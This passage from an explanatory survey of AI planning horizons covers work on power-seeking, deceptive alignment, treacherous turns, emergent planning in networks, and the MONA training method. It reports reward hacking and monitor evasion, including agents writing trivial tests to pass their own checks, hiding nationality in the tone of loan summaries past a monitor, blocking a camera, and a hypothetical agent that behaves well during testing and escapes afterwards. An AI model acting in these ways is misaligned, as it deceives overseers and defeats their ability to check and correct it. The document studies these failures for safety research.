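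Turner and colleagues also show that power changes smoothly with γ, so an action that leads to more power at γ = 1 also does so at values slightly below 1. They leave open whether such actions are also optimal for most reward functions at those values, and they only conjecture that optimal agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. So the theorems don't prove that each increase in the discount horizon makes power-seeking more common, although people who make the argument often cite them as if they did.

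They are also limited as evidence about trained systems. They cover optimal policies in finite environments where the agent sees the full state, and even superhuman trained policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. "Most reward functions" also counts every reshuffling equally, while designers try to choose good rewards. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over to more realistic systems, which seems plausible for agents that come close to maximising reward over long periods. But experiments are needed to determine whether a particular trained system resists shutdown.

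### Rules for long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed how governments should address this concern. They argue that capable reinforcement learning agents, and "long-term planning agents" in general, have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control. That broader category includes reinforcement learning agents, which may act without any search, so limiting a system's lookahead depth probably wouldn't exclude it.

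They also expect tests to miss the danger. Suppose an agent can get a reward of 1 a day by behaving well, or 10 a day once it has escaped oversight, and a test lasts 30 days. If it misbehaves during the test, its developers shut it down. If it recognises the test and counts rewards far enough ahead, its best plan is to behave for 30 days and escape afterwards, so it would get the same test result as a safe agent.

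Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting. Their case for a ban would apply even if such agents were extremely useful, so a ban could sacrifice much more benefit than leaving out planning that a task doesn't need.

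A regulator would have to decide which systems count as long-term planners, but a trained network's horizon isn't explicitly marked. *Position* (2025) proposes regulating AI agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously. Regulators could observe these action sequences more easily than a system's goals, but this criterion is closer to task length than to the discount horizon. A system can act alone for a long time while optimizing only immediate rewards.

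### Long-term goals from short-term training

Christiano mainly objected that Barak and Edelman had considered only one way to get AI with long-term goals, in which developers deliberately train such an AI because they want better long-term plans. He described two ways that training on short tasks could produce long-term goals by accident, neither of which requires the AI to be better than people at long-term planning.

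One begins with *tampering*, in which a system interferes with the measurements that determine its reward. Suppose a company trains an AI to write software for its servers. Reviewers could read the code and judge it on paper, but the company will often get better results by running it and rewarding the AI for what the logs and users report in the first hour. The trouble could then develop in four steps:

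1. The AI learns to write code that hides errors from the logs or fakes user reports, since this also raises its reward.
2. Weeks later, the company talks to users directly and discovers the problem.
3. It labels the bad code as an example of what not to do and trains the AI on it.
4. The AI stops tampering altogether, or it learns to tamper only in ways the company won't discover.

To hide its tampering successfully, an AI has to consider what people will find weeks later. The company has lengthened the AI's horizon even though it wanted help only with short tasks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) have since proposed MONA, a training method to prevent this kind of multi-step reward hacking.

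Selection could have the same effect without any training on the bad examples. Christiano imagined a population of AI systems in which 95% have short-term goals and 5% have long-term goals. Suppose there are 100 systems, the short-term ones all tamper whenever they would gain from it, and each inspection catches and removes half of them. About 3 short-term systems remain after five inspections. If the 5 long-term systems behave well throughout, they then make up about 63% of the population.

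Edelman doubted that companies would let this happen. He expected some tampering to come to light and hurt the company that used the AI. He compared a misaligned AI to a bad employee or shoddy accounting, which companies take expensive steps to avoid. He thought the argument would be much stronger if nearly all the harm fell on other people, as it does with carbon emissions.

Christiano agreed that companies would notice problems that affected their profits, but he worried that they would respond by quickly retraining the AI, which removes the visible problems and may teach it to hide the rest. He seems right that companies' interest in avoiding losses doesn't ensure that they fix the underlying problem, because it also gives them a reason to retrain. He put the chance of tampering becoming a significant problem with roughly the methods of 2022 at 40%, but called this a wild guess.

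The other route is *deceptive alignment*, in which a system behaves well during training to protect a different goal. Barak and Edelman argued that short-term training will reliably produce a long-term goal only if that goal helps with the training objective. Their example was GPT-3, a 2020 language model trained to predict the next token. Text that repeats "blah" forever is very easy to predict after ten or so repetitions, so a system that maximised its total score over a long text might accept a few bad predictions at the start to get easy ones later. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

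Deceptive alignment could lead training to favour systems with long-term goals. Suppose that, partway through training, a system has a long-term goal and understands that training will change the goal if it scores badly. It then has a reason to score well, whatever the goal is. Many long-term goals would therefore produce the same good behaviour, but few short-term goals would. Christiano estimated a roughly 25% chance that this would soon become a serious problem and resist simple fixes.

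Edelman called the idea speculative but plausible. He suggested that developers might be able to penalise long-term goals if those goals are in a separate part of the system. He also expected an ordinary short-term system to score better, because it can learn from millions of episodes how to do the task, whereas a system with a different goal has to work out in each episode why doing the task serves that goal.

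A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a reason to doubt that training would favour short-term goals. A system that already seeks reward might also respond to incentives outside its current task. These distant incentives probably won't conflict with the immediate ones, so a system that responds to both would behave in training like one that responds only to the immediate ones. If that is right, training on short tasks doesn't determine how far ahead the resulting system's goals extend.

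Edelman's best reply is that deception would have to occur in almost every training run for long-term AI to be the only powerful kind. If it occurred in half of them, the other half would still produce useful short-term systems. Christiano agreed that this would be a much better situation, but pointed out that developers might be unable to tell the short-term systems from the deceptive ones. A short discount horizon in training would then still have some value as a precaution, but it wouldn't prove that the finished system is short-term.

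### Short plans can do great harm

A short horizon limits how long a system will wait for a reward, but it doesn't limit the damage a single action can do. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 for taking the corridor and 1.1 for driving through a glass door. With γ = 0, it drives through the door. One critic of short horizons imagined a system with a one-second horizon that uses up the world's resources in the first half-second to do better in the second half.

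The length of a step and what the system can do in one step both matter. A single action that launches a program or moves a company's money may have effects that last for years, even though the system ignores them.

The usual reply is that very large harms take preparation. Barak and Edelman suggest that taking over the world might require setting up many companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret. A system that optimizes only over the next few steps has no reason to start such projects. Kosoy also accepted that a short enough planning horizon reduces a system's incentive to cause unintended consequences.

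But the preparation could happen for other reasons. In an exchange with Edelman, the researcher Sam Marks described a system that learns to write profitable business plans by imitating human ones. By accident, its goal is to minimize the number stored at a certain place in its computer's memory before the current task ends. During training, this number measures its errors, so it writes good plans. After years of profitable plans, the system may control enough resources to take over the computers it runs on and change the number directly. It would then have a short-term reason to take a catastrophic action that it had never planned.

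Edelman thought this system was closer to a long-term agent than Marks suggested. He argued that if its predictions were good enough, it would foresee that disempowering people would be useful and include that in its earlier plans. This reply applies to a system that chooses plans for their predicted long-term results. It is less convincing for the version whose goal concerns only the number in memory during the current task, because a later takeover would not serve that goal. Marks's example also requires an unusual accident and extraordinary access, so it is better evidence for restricting a system's access than for expecting this particular failure.

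Short-term goals can also be hard to specify. Barak and Edelman hope that people with short-term AI could defend their computers against a long-term AI. Kosoy asked how they would define "prevent hacking" precisely enough for an AI to pursue it. Barak answered that experts already catalogue and score security flaws, and that a program can check whether an attack works. Kosoy accepted that hacking was a poor example for her case, but noted that a proof about software doesn't rule out a flaw in the hardware, and that defences against biological attacks would be much harder to verify.

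### Have Barak and Edelman changed their minds?

Neither Barak nor Edelman appears to have published an explicit revision of the essay, which was closer to Barak's views than to Edelman's when it came out. Edelman did qualify it in the discussion that followed. He expressed doubts about the evidence on chief executives. The essay had suggested that safe short-term components might be extracted from a long-term system, but he agreed that this would probably be extremely hard. He also agreed that the argument should lower some people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe without ruling one out. Christiano's estimate was roughly 10–20%.

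According to a footnote in the essay, training on short episodes might accidentally produce long-term goals, but preventing this would be easier than giving a long-term AI the right goals. Barak now works on alignment at OpenAI and is still a professor at Harvard. His alignment work is consistent with the essay, which supported more research on what happens inside neural networks and on using short-term AI to monitor other systems.

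## Whether an explicit planner is safer than a trained policy

Training a system on short tasks doesn't guarantee that its goals are short-term, so developers want to look inside it to see what its goals are. This seems easier with an explicit planner, which searches a world model for good actions. The planner's objective, model and lookahead depth are separate parts that people can find and change, whereas a trained policy mixes everything it has learned into one set of weights.

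Researchers disagree about whether having parts that people can inspect makes planners safer. A part that people can inspect may still be wrong, and a search may find a harmful plan that a less capable system would miss. A policy trained without a planner may also learn to plan.

### Parts that people can inspect

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, set out a design for an explicit planner in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He has since promoted the approach as "objective-driven AI". In outline, the system chooses its actions as follows:

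1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. The system considers possible actions, and a world model predicts the states they would lead to.
3. An *intrinsic cost* module gives each predicted state a number for the agent's "discomfort", where lower is better.
4. A trainable critic estimates the costs that lie further ahead.
5. The system searches for the actions with the lowest total cost and carries them out.

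The intrinsic cost works like a reward with its sign reversed. Designers write it, and learning can't change it. LeCun suggests terms for physical damage and low energy, for curiosity, and for social drives such as finding people's pain unpleasant. Another module, the configurator, can adjust the cost to suit the task. He argues that such a system would be controllable and steerable.

Suppose the designers of the warehouse robot want it to stay at least a metre from people. If the robot uses a planner, they can make it reject any plan predicted to bring it closer, and the rule takes effect at the next decision. They can also check where the world model predicts people will walk. With a trained policy, they would have to add a penalty to the reward, retrain and test the result, and they still couldn't identify the part of the network that keeps the robot away from people.

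This advantage shrinks when the parts are large neural networks. LeCun's critic learns from experience, and to estimate future costs well it may develop its own predictions of what will happen, separate from those of the part labelled "world model". Because the critic also acts as a value function, the system can act on distant costs even when its lookahead depth is limited. An operator who wants better results can also easily raise that limit without any new training, possibly to a depth nobody has tested.

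### Proving that a plan is safe

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a stricter approach that they called "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts: a world model, a *safety specification* that defines acceptable effects mathematically, and a *verifier* that provides a proof that the system meets the specification in the model. For the warehouse robot, the process might go like this:

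1. Engineers model the warehouse, including how fast the robot can stop and how people move, and allow for a range of possibilities wherever they are unsure.
2. They specify that the chance of hitting someone must be at most one in a million over a shift of 10,000 steps.
3. The robot's control system proposes a plan or a policy.
4. The verifier looks for a proof that the chance of a collision is at most one in 10 billion at every step. Over 10,000 steps, these chances add up to at most one in a million.
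5. If the verifier finds a proof, the robot goes ahead. Otherwise it does something that engineers have already proved safe, such as stopping.

A verifier could check a trained policy against the same model, so the proposal doesn't depend on an explicit planner. A planner may be easier to check, because a short plan covers far fewer situations than a policy does.

The proof guarantees safety only if the model and the specification are correct. If the engineers leave wet floors out of the model, the robot may hit someone despite a valid proof. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) lists this proposal among several that need an accurate predictive model. It describes a major obstacle to all of them, which is that model-free agents may become capable in complex environments before people can model those environments accurately.

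### A perfect model with the wrong objective

A planner with an accurate world model can still do harm if its objective is wrong. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that the intrinsic cost is the weak point of LeCun's design. Byrnes is an alignment researcher who works mainly on AI with a learned world model and a planner, so he accepts much of LeCun's picture of how future systems will work.

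Some of LeCun's suggested terms would give a system reasons to seek power. For example, a robot penalized for low energy has a reason to secure its own electricity in case people refuse to recharge it. Deleting that term wouldn't help much, because even an ordinary goal, such as designing a better solar cell, creates similar reasons.

The terms meant to make the system kind are a harder problem. LeCun describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes fills in the details. In his version, people watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame for interaction with people, their joy, their company, praise for the robot, and pain. A network learns to predict the ratings, and the intrinsic cost module uses their weighted average, with pain weighted negatively.

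Suppose the five ratings have equal weight, so the score is (interaction + joy + company + praise − pain)/5. The robot considers two plans. The second plan and its ratings come from Byrnes, but the first plan's ratings are invented.

| Plan | Interaction | Joy | Company | Praise | Pain | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help people around the house | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 4.2 |
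| Strap people to beds and keep them on morphine and heroin | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 8.0 |

In the second plan, the people become so delirious that they keep thanking the robot for leaving the drip on. A perfect dynamics model predicts this, and the planner chooses the drip because 8.0 is higher than 4.2.

Now suppose the model is less accurate and wrongly predicts that the people will break free and be furious, which scores 0.2. The planner then helps around the house. Correcting the model would make the robot's behaviour much worse. The accurate model might even predict that people would refuse if asked beforehand, but the score does not depend on their answer.

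Byrnes thinks the robot might not do this, because its critic learns from past costs, and a robot that has never drugged anyone may not expect a good score from trying. He compares this with his own lack of interest in heroin. But he thinks some failure of this kind is likely, because the score network has to rate scenes unlike any that people labelled, and the critic has to rate plans unlike anything the robot has done. A planner that compares many plans will tend to pick ones that these networks overrate, just as it picks plans that benefit from errors in a learned model. In one of his examples, an AI gets good scores from watching films of happy people, then finds that odd changes to a film's textures raise the score much further.

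In response, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes changes to LeCun's architecture that might address these problems. A more general reply is that a planner maximises an evaluation of its own internal representations, not anything in the world directly, and these representations may include learned concepts such as honesty or consent. If developers could tie the evaluation to the right concepts, a harder search would produce more reliably honest plans. In the example, subtracting 10 points for any plan without consent would lower the heroin plan's score to −2.

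However, the search may also find plans that the network wrongly classifies as consensual, such as getting a signature from someone who is already sedated. Developers have commercial reasons to defend against this kind of error, because a planner that often chooses plans based on errors in its model will fail at ordinary tasks. But fixing mistakes about physics may not fix mistakes about consent, because a mistake about physics tends to show up when the plan fails, while a mistake about consent may never lower the robot's score.

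A model-free policy trained in the same accurate simulator, with the same score, would have the same incentive to drug people. It would have to discover the behaviour during training, which might take a very long time but would give developers a chance to notice it. A planner could first work out the plan after deployment. But a planner can show its plan to a person before carrying it out, which an ordinary policy can't do.

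### Whether deception needs a built-in planner

Byrnes also has a hunch that explicit planning is what makes an AI capable of the most dangerous behaviour. He was responding to *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture. The post argued that planning algorithms would probably emerge inside large reinforcement learning agents, and probably already had in a weak sense.

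In a comment on that post, Byrnes guessed that future general AI will have a planner that people wrote into the code. He also guessed that systems without one won't manage a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on its overseers once it can win. He acknowledged that he couldn't prove this and that evolution is a counterexample in principle, because it produced humans by trial and error, without a planner.

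One reason for the hunch is that an agent without a built-in planner "won't work very well". If so, leaving out the planner would make the system safer by making it less capable, which contradicts the premise that developers can give up planning with little loss of capability.

The opposite hunch is that a learned planning procedure could be much better than a hand-written one, since general learning methods with plenty of computing power have often beaten hand-designed methods. DeepSeek-R1 offers some support because it learned to check and revise its own reasoning after DeepSeek had given up on tree search. A language model that can write at length is also a middle case, because its design makes step-by-step reasoning easy to learn but doesn't require it. A network that must choose a move in one pass through a fixed number of layers has much less room to plan.

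### By any means available

In a later essay, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) puts planning and reinforcement learning in the same category. He starts by noting that an AI able to build companies or found new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random. He thinks only two explanations for such abilities work in practice.

One is *consequentialism*, where a system searches for actions that bring about certain outcomes. He argues that reinforcement learning and model-based planning both work this way, because both look for actions that maximise an objective "by any means available". A planner searches through plans when it acts, while training searches through policies beforehand. Either search can turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

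Byrnes's other explanation is imitation, where a system predicts what a skilled person would do and does the same. He thinks language models get nearly all of their abilities this way and so aren't ruthless by default. But he doesn't expect imitation to take AI far beyond human knowledge, so he thinks developers will eventually have to rely on consequentialism.

Earlier experiments support his grouping. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents exploited flaws in their simulator after model-free training, and DeepSeek's language model learned to exploit a reward model's mistakes without tree search. Leaving out a planner evidently doesn't stop a system from exploiting a bad objective. These cases don't show that such systems will lie to people or harm them.

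Commenters on the essay objected to its account of language models. Reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of these models' training, which weakens the claim that their abilities come from imitation. A system that starts by imitating people may also keep human-like goals as further training makes it more capable. And people make discoveries without being ruthless, so a good enough imitation of them might too.

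Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. For science to advance inside the box, he argues, there must be some way to choose which new ideas to keep. Errors would pile up if the models kept whatever seemed right, but if they kept what worked, consequentialism would gradually replace what they had learned from people. One commenter replied that people also judge ideas by whether they work, and that social instincts keep most of them from becoming ruthless.

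Neither side has direct evidence about such a box. DeepSeek-R1's large gain in competition mathematics is hard to reconcile with the idea that reinforcement learning adds very little, unless it mainly brought out abilities the model already had. Byrnes cites several papers that take roughly that view.

### Planning that nobody built in

The argument for leaving out the planner also assumes that the policy won't learn to plan by itself. Researchers have tested this assumption most thoroughly in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

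In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network called DRC with an ordinary model-free method. Its memory is laid out as a grid, like the game board, and the main version runs three rounds of computation before each move. DRC has no search program, and nobody gave it a world model or trained it to predict the next state.

After a billion steps of training, DRC solved 99% of new levels. I2A, an agent designed to look ahead with a learned model, solved 84%. Guez and colleagues then tested for behaviour that they would expect from a planner:

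- DRC could handle harder puzzles than it had trained on. With seven boxes instead of the usual four, its performance fell by only 3.5%, compared with a reported 34% for I2A.
- DRC benefited from time to think. When the researchers made it wait for up to ten steps before its first move, it solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. A simpler network with memory but no grid didn't improve.

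On the hardest levels, a larger version of DRC solved 80% in less than 48 minutes of testing. A tree search guided by a small DRC network solved 94% but took ten hours, more than 12 times as long. Explicit search could therefore still find solutions that the larger network missed.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), by Taufeeque and colleagues, also reports gains from extra computation. But a network might benefit from extra computation by using complicated rules of thumb rather than planning, so Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for plans inside a DRC network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

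The researchers used *linear probes*, which are simple formulas that predict a fact from a network's internal numbers. For each square on the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square. Both did far better than similar probes applied to the board itself, so the network must have worked out much of the answer.

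The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets over successive rounds of computation. In some levels, the network started with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, the predictions became more accurate over the 15 extra rounds of computation.

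To find out whether the network used these plans, they built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. As the agent played, they added the pattern for "never" to the network's internal numbers for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when they added random patterns of similar size instead.

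| Layer altered | Agent's own route: probe patterns | Random patterns | Route for a box: probe patterns | Random patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe patterns worked much better than random patterns, although results for the random ones varied widely. Adding the probe patterns also changed the rest of the decoded plan, so the agent seems to have made a new plan instead of simply being pushed off course. In copies of the network saved during training, extra thinking time began to help at about the same point that plans could first be decoded.

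*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism in a similar Sokoban network. Some of the connections that extend a plan from square to square encode how each action changes a position. The network learned this part of a world model through model-free training.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero's network playing without search. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. They also replaced the network's activations for particular squares with activations from a slightly different position. Replacing those for squares involved in the future moves had an unusually large effect on the move the network chose. These results show that a network can look ahead without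 a search program, but not that model-free training teaches it to, because Leela's network learned from tree searches. Bush and colleagues also point out that the chess study didn't test for a wider ability to plan.

The Sokoban evidence is stronger on that point, but Sokoban suits a network whose memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in an agent playing a simplified Pac-Man and in a different kind of network playing Sokoban. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) looks for implicit planning in a setting less like a puzzle, where agents search for food in a large area with predators.

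These results weaken the case for leaving out an explicit planner to make a system safer, because the network may learn to plan anyway, and developers can't set the depth of a learned planner. They are mildly encouraging about inspection, since researchers could read and change the network's plans with very simple tools. That was possible partly because the researchers could guess what a Sokoban plan would look like, and a plan to deceive someone would be much harder to guess.

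### When an agent must contain a world model

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove that any agent, however it was trained, must contain a world model if it is good enough at a wide enough range of goals. They use "world model" to mean an estimate of the probability that each action will lead from one state to another, though *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the phrase has many meanings.

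The theorem applies under these conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states, its rules don't change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and has at least two actions.
- The agent receives a goal as an input and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The longest sequence has *goal depth* n, which counts subgoals and is separate from lookahead depth.
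- For every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If the best agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time.

It is then possible to estimate the probability P of any transition from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The method infers a probability from the agent's choices between bets, without requiring the agent to report the probability or anyone to inspect its internals. Suppose someone wants to know how often a robot gets across an icy patch. They give it a goal with two options: cross the patch successfully at most k times in 100 attempts, or more than k times. The robot's first action shows which option it has chosen. If it prefers "more than 89" to "at most 89" but prefers "at most 90" to "more than 90", its choices imply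 a success rate of about 90%.

For a true probability of 90% and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 14 percentage points when n = 11, 4.5 when n = 101 and 1.4 when n = 1,001. An agent that can carry out longer sequences of subgoals must therefore contain a more accurate model.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered a good model as long as the agents did well on average, and the error shrank as goal depth increased, at about the predicted rate.

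They also prove that the result doesn't hold for an agent that cares only about the next step. Its choices may show which of two actions is more likely to work, but they can't be used to bound either action's probability of working. Such an agent can be optimal without learning a world model.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original result to agents that can't see the full state and to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. It also shows that an agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original required.

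Richens and colleagues prove that a general agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a world model, and they conclude that there is no "model-free path" to such agents. This conclusion holds for the finished agent, but developers can still train it without giving it a model. The theorem doesn't cover a policy with one fixed task, such as the racing drone's, because that policy takes no goals as input. Richens and colleagues also say the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the information to plan.

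The model may also be least accurate about rare, dangerous outcomes, which matter most for safety. Suppose an action has a 0.1% chance of starting a fire. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error can reach 0.47 percentage points, nearly five times the true probability. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions even if its model gives the fire zero probability.

Richens and colleagues hope that researchers will extract world models from capable agents and use them to check plans. This could supply the world model that guaranteed safe AI needs. The method recovers what the agent's choices imply about the effects of its actions. It takes the agent's goal as given, so it can't reveal a goal the agent is hiding.

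## What limiting the horizon protects against and what it costs

Developers can't yet reliably determine a system's goals, so some researchers suggest limiting how far ahead it looks, or how far ahead its training rewards it for looking. The main methods limit different horizons.

| Method | Horizon it limits | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower the discount factor γ | Discount horizon | A large distant reward still counts, and so does any harmful action that pays off at once |
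| Cap the lookahead depth | Lookahead depth | A value function can still favour actions for their distant rewards |
| Reward one step at a time | Discount horizon, cut to a single step | The system can do harm within one step or mislead whoever scores it |
| Split the job into bounded tasks with review between them | Task length | Harm can happen inside a task, and reviewers can miss a problem spread over several tasks |

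With γ = 0.8, which gives a discount horizon of 5 steps, a reward of 1,000 that is 20 steps away is still worth about 11.5 now, so an agent would give up an immediate reward of 10 to pursue it.

A fixed cut-off, which ignores every reward more than a few steps away, avoids this problem, but later rewards can still influence the agent indirectly. If the cut-off is five steps, the five-step window moves forward with each action. Rewards outside the current window therefore affect the agent's later choices, and those choices affect how much reward it can get inside the current window. Farquhar and colleagues expect these effects to be hard to predict, but probably milder than those of optimising for the later rewards directly.

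Splitting a job into shorter tasks shortens the horizon of the system's incentives only if training also treats the tasks separately. Suppose the warehouse robot's shift of 10,000 steps is split into 100 tasks of 100 steps, with a review after each. If training still adds up the rewards for the whole shift, the robot can gain by using one task to prepare for the next, for example by hiding damaged parcels where the next reviewer won't look.

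Rewarding every step has the same weakness. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner of Google DeepMind said that "process supervision" now usually means giving a reward for each step while training the system to maximise the sum. A step that earns little reward can then be worth taking because it increases the reward for a later step.

### How MONA assigns credit

Lindner and his colleagues designed MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, to remove that incentive. It targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward through a strategy its designers don't want, using at least two steps that only work together.

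MONA trains the agent to choose the action a in state s that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person, a team or another AI model, and must judge the action without seeing what it leads to. Training gives the action no credit for later rewards, as if γ were 0. The agent can still learn to work towards distant results, but only through steps that look useful to the overseer.

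The method requires few changes to standard training. Developers collect ordinary episodes, split them into one-step episodes, add the approval scores, and run the usual policy-gradient update.

For example, suppose an agent writes tests for a computer program and then writes the program. It can write thorough tests or trivial ones. The overseer scores the tests, and the program's score depends on how many of them it passes. All the scores in this example are invented.

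| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overseer's score for the tests | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Score for the program | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Credit for the choice of tests, ordinary training | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Credit for the choice of tests, MONA | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Suppose the agent is equally likely at first to write either kind of test, and tries each once. Ordinary training compares each total with the average of 1.45, so trivial tests get a credit of 0.15 and thorough ones get −0.15. With the same update rule and step size as in the grid example, the probability of trivial tests rises from 50% to about 52%. MONA compares the overseer's scores with their average of 0.7, and the probability falls to about 49%. Over many updates, the agent comes to write trivial tests routinely under ordinary training but rarely under MONA.

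The result depends on the overseer preferring thorough tests at least slightly. If the overseer scored both kinds 0.8, MONA wouldn't favor either, and the agent's choice would depend on its existing habits. If the overseer preferred trivial tests, MONA would reinforce them.

### The three environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the two that used language models, both methods received the same score for each step, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed later scores back to earlier steps.

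Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a Python problem and then a solution. Another copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. The copy that wrote the code started with a prompt telling it to be a bad programmer, because otherwise it would have had little left to learn.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained agent had found the shortcut. Given a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, the ordinarily trained agents earned a higher measured reward, but the MONA agents' programs did better on tests the agents never saw.

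In the loan task, the agent summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues deliberately biased the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

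The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinarily trained agent scored well above that without setting off the monitor, because it had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinarily trained agent's decisions often changed, while the MONA agent's did not.

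The monitor mattered very little. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information in its tone. They suspect the model was reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

In Camera Dropbox, an agent on a 4×4 grid gets a reward for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want it to push in only one, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both into the hole and collect two rewards. The approval scores came from the value function of a policy that does the task as intended.

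With a horizon of one step, the agent behaved as intended. It blocked the camera more often as Farquhar and colleagues lengthened the horizon. When they started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera, the agent unlearned the behavior. So MONA can both steer an agent away from discovering bad strategies and stop rewarding one it already knows.

### When the overseer is fooled

MONA doesn't address tricks that fit into one step. In the coding environment, the agent sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues discouraged this with a small penalty for long programs. They argue that single-step tricks are usually easier to spot than multi-step ones. This seems right for code a reviewer can read in full, but less so for flattery or a persuasive false claim.

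Filan questioned the coding result, arguing that a rater checking only correctness would give trivial tests full marks, so MONA would not favor thorough ones. Lindner agreed in principle, but thought the rater probably scored better tests slightly higher, much as a human reviewer would. His team hadn't run the experiment with a rater that checked only correctness, so the coding result may depend partly on an effect that nobody measured.

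The approval also has to be independent of real outcomes. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model and used its decision as the approval score. The agent quickly learned to influence the frozen model through the tone of its summaries, and decisions depended on nationality again. In the extreme case, the overseer plays out every action in the real environment and scores the final result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

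In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a similar problem with human overseers. People who approve an action usually imagine where it will lead, and what they imagine can mislead them. Suppose an AI writes the opening of a book, and an editor approves it because the finished book seems likely to sell. The editor may not realise that the book will sell because it is skilful propaganda. The AI then gets immediate approval for a harmful plan that succeeds much later.

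Lindner accepted that the best possible policy under MONA might behave this way, but thought training was unlikely to find it, since each step towards it would have to look good on its own. Filan replied that the danger comes from an overseer who can predict the good result but not how the system will get it. A prediction market that forecasts only profits could be in that position, and so could a manager who approves a new company without knowing how it will make money. An overseer who doesn't foresee the payoff won't reward the set-up move, and one who understands the whole plan will reject it.

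Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent gains nothing from controlling future states or rewards for their own sake. Their proof doesn't rule out a multi-step hack, because the agent might stumble on a set-up move that also happens to earn approval. Training on short steps might also produce long-term goals by accident, as described in the discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay.

### How much performance MONA gives up

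In the coding environment, MONA produced better programs than ordinary training. This comparison doesn't properly measure how much performance MONA sacrifices, because Farquhar and colleagues chose environments where the reward was wrong. When an agent can raise its score by cheating, a method that prevents cheating will naturally look good. A proper measurement requires a task with the right reward, where ordinary training has nothing to exploit.

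MONA is one step of lookahead using the overseer's value function. In theory, the agent acts optimally if that function is perfect, and if the function accurately gives the measured reward an expert would earn from each state, the agent earns at least as much as the expert. MONA can therefore improve on imitating the expert.

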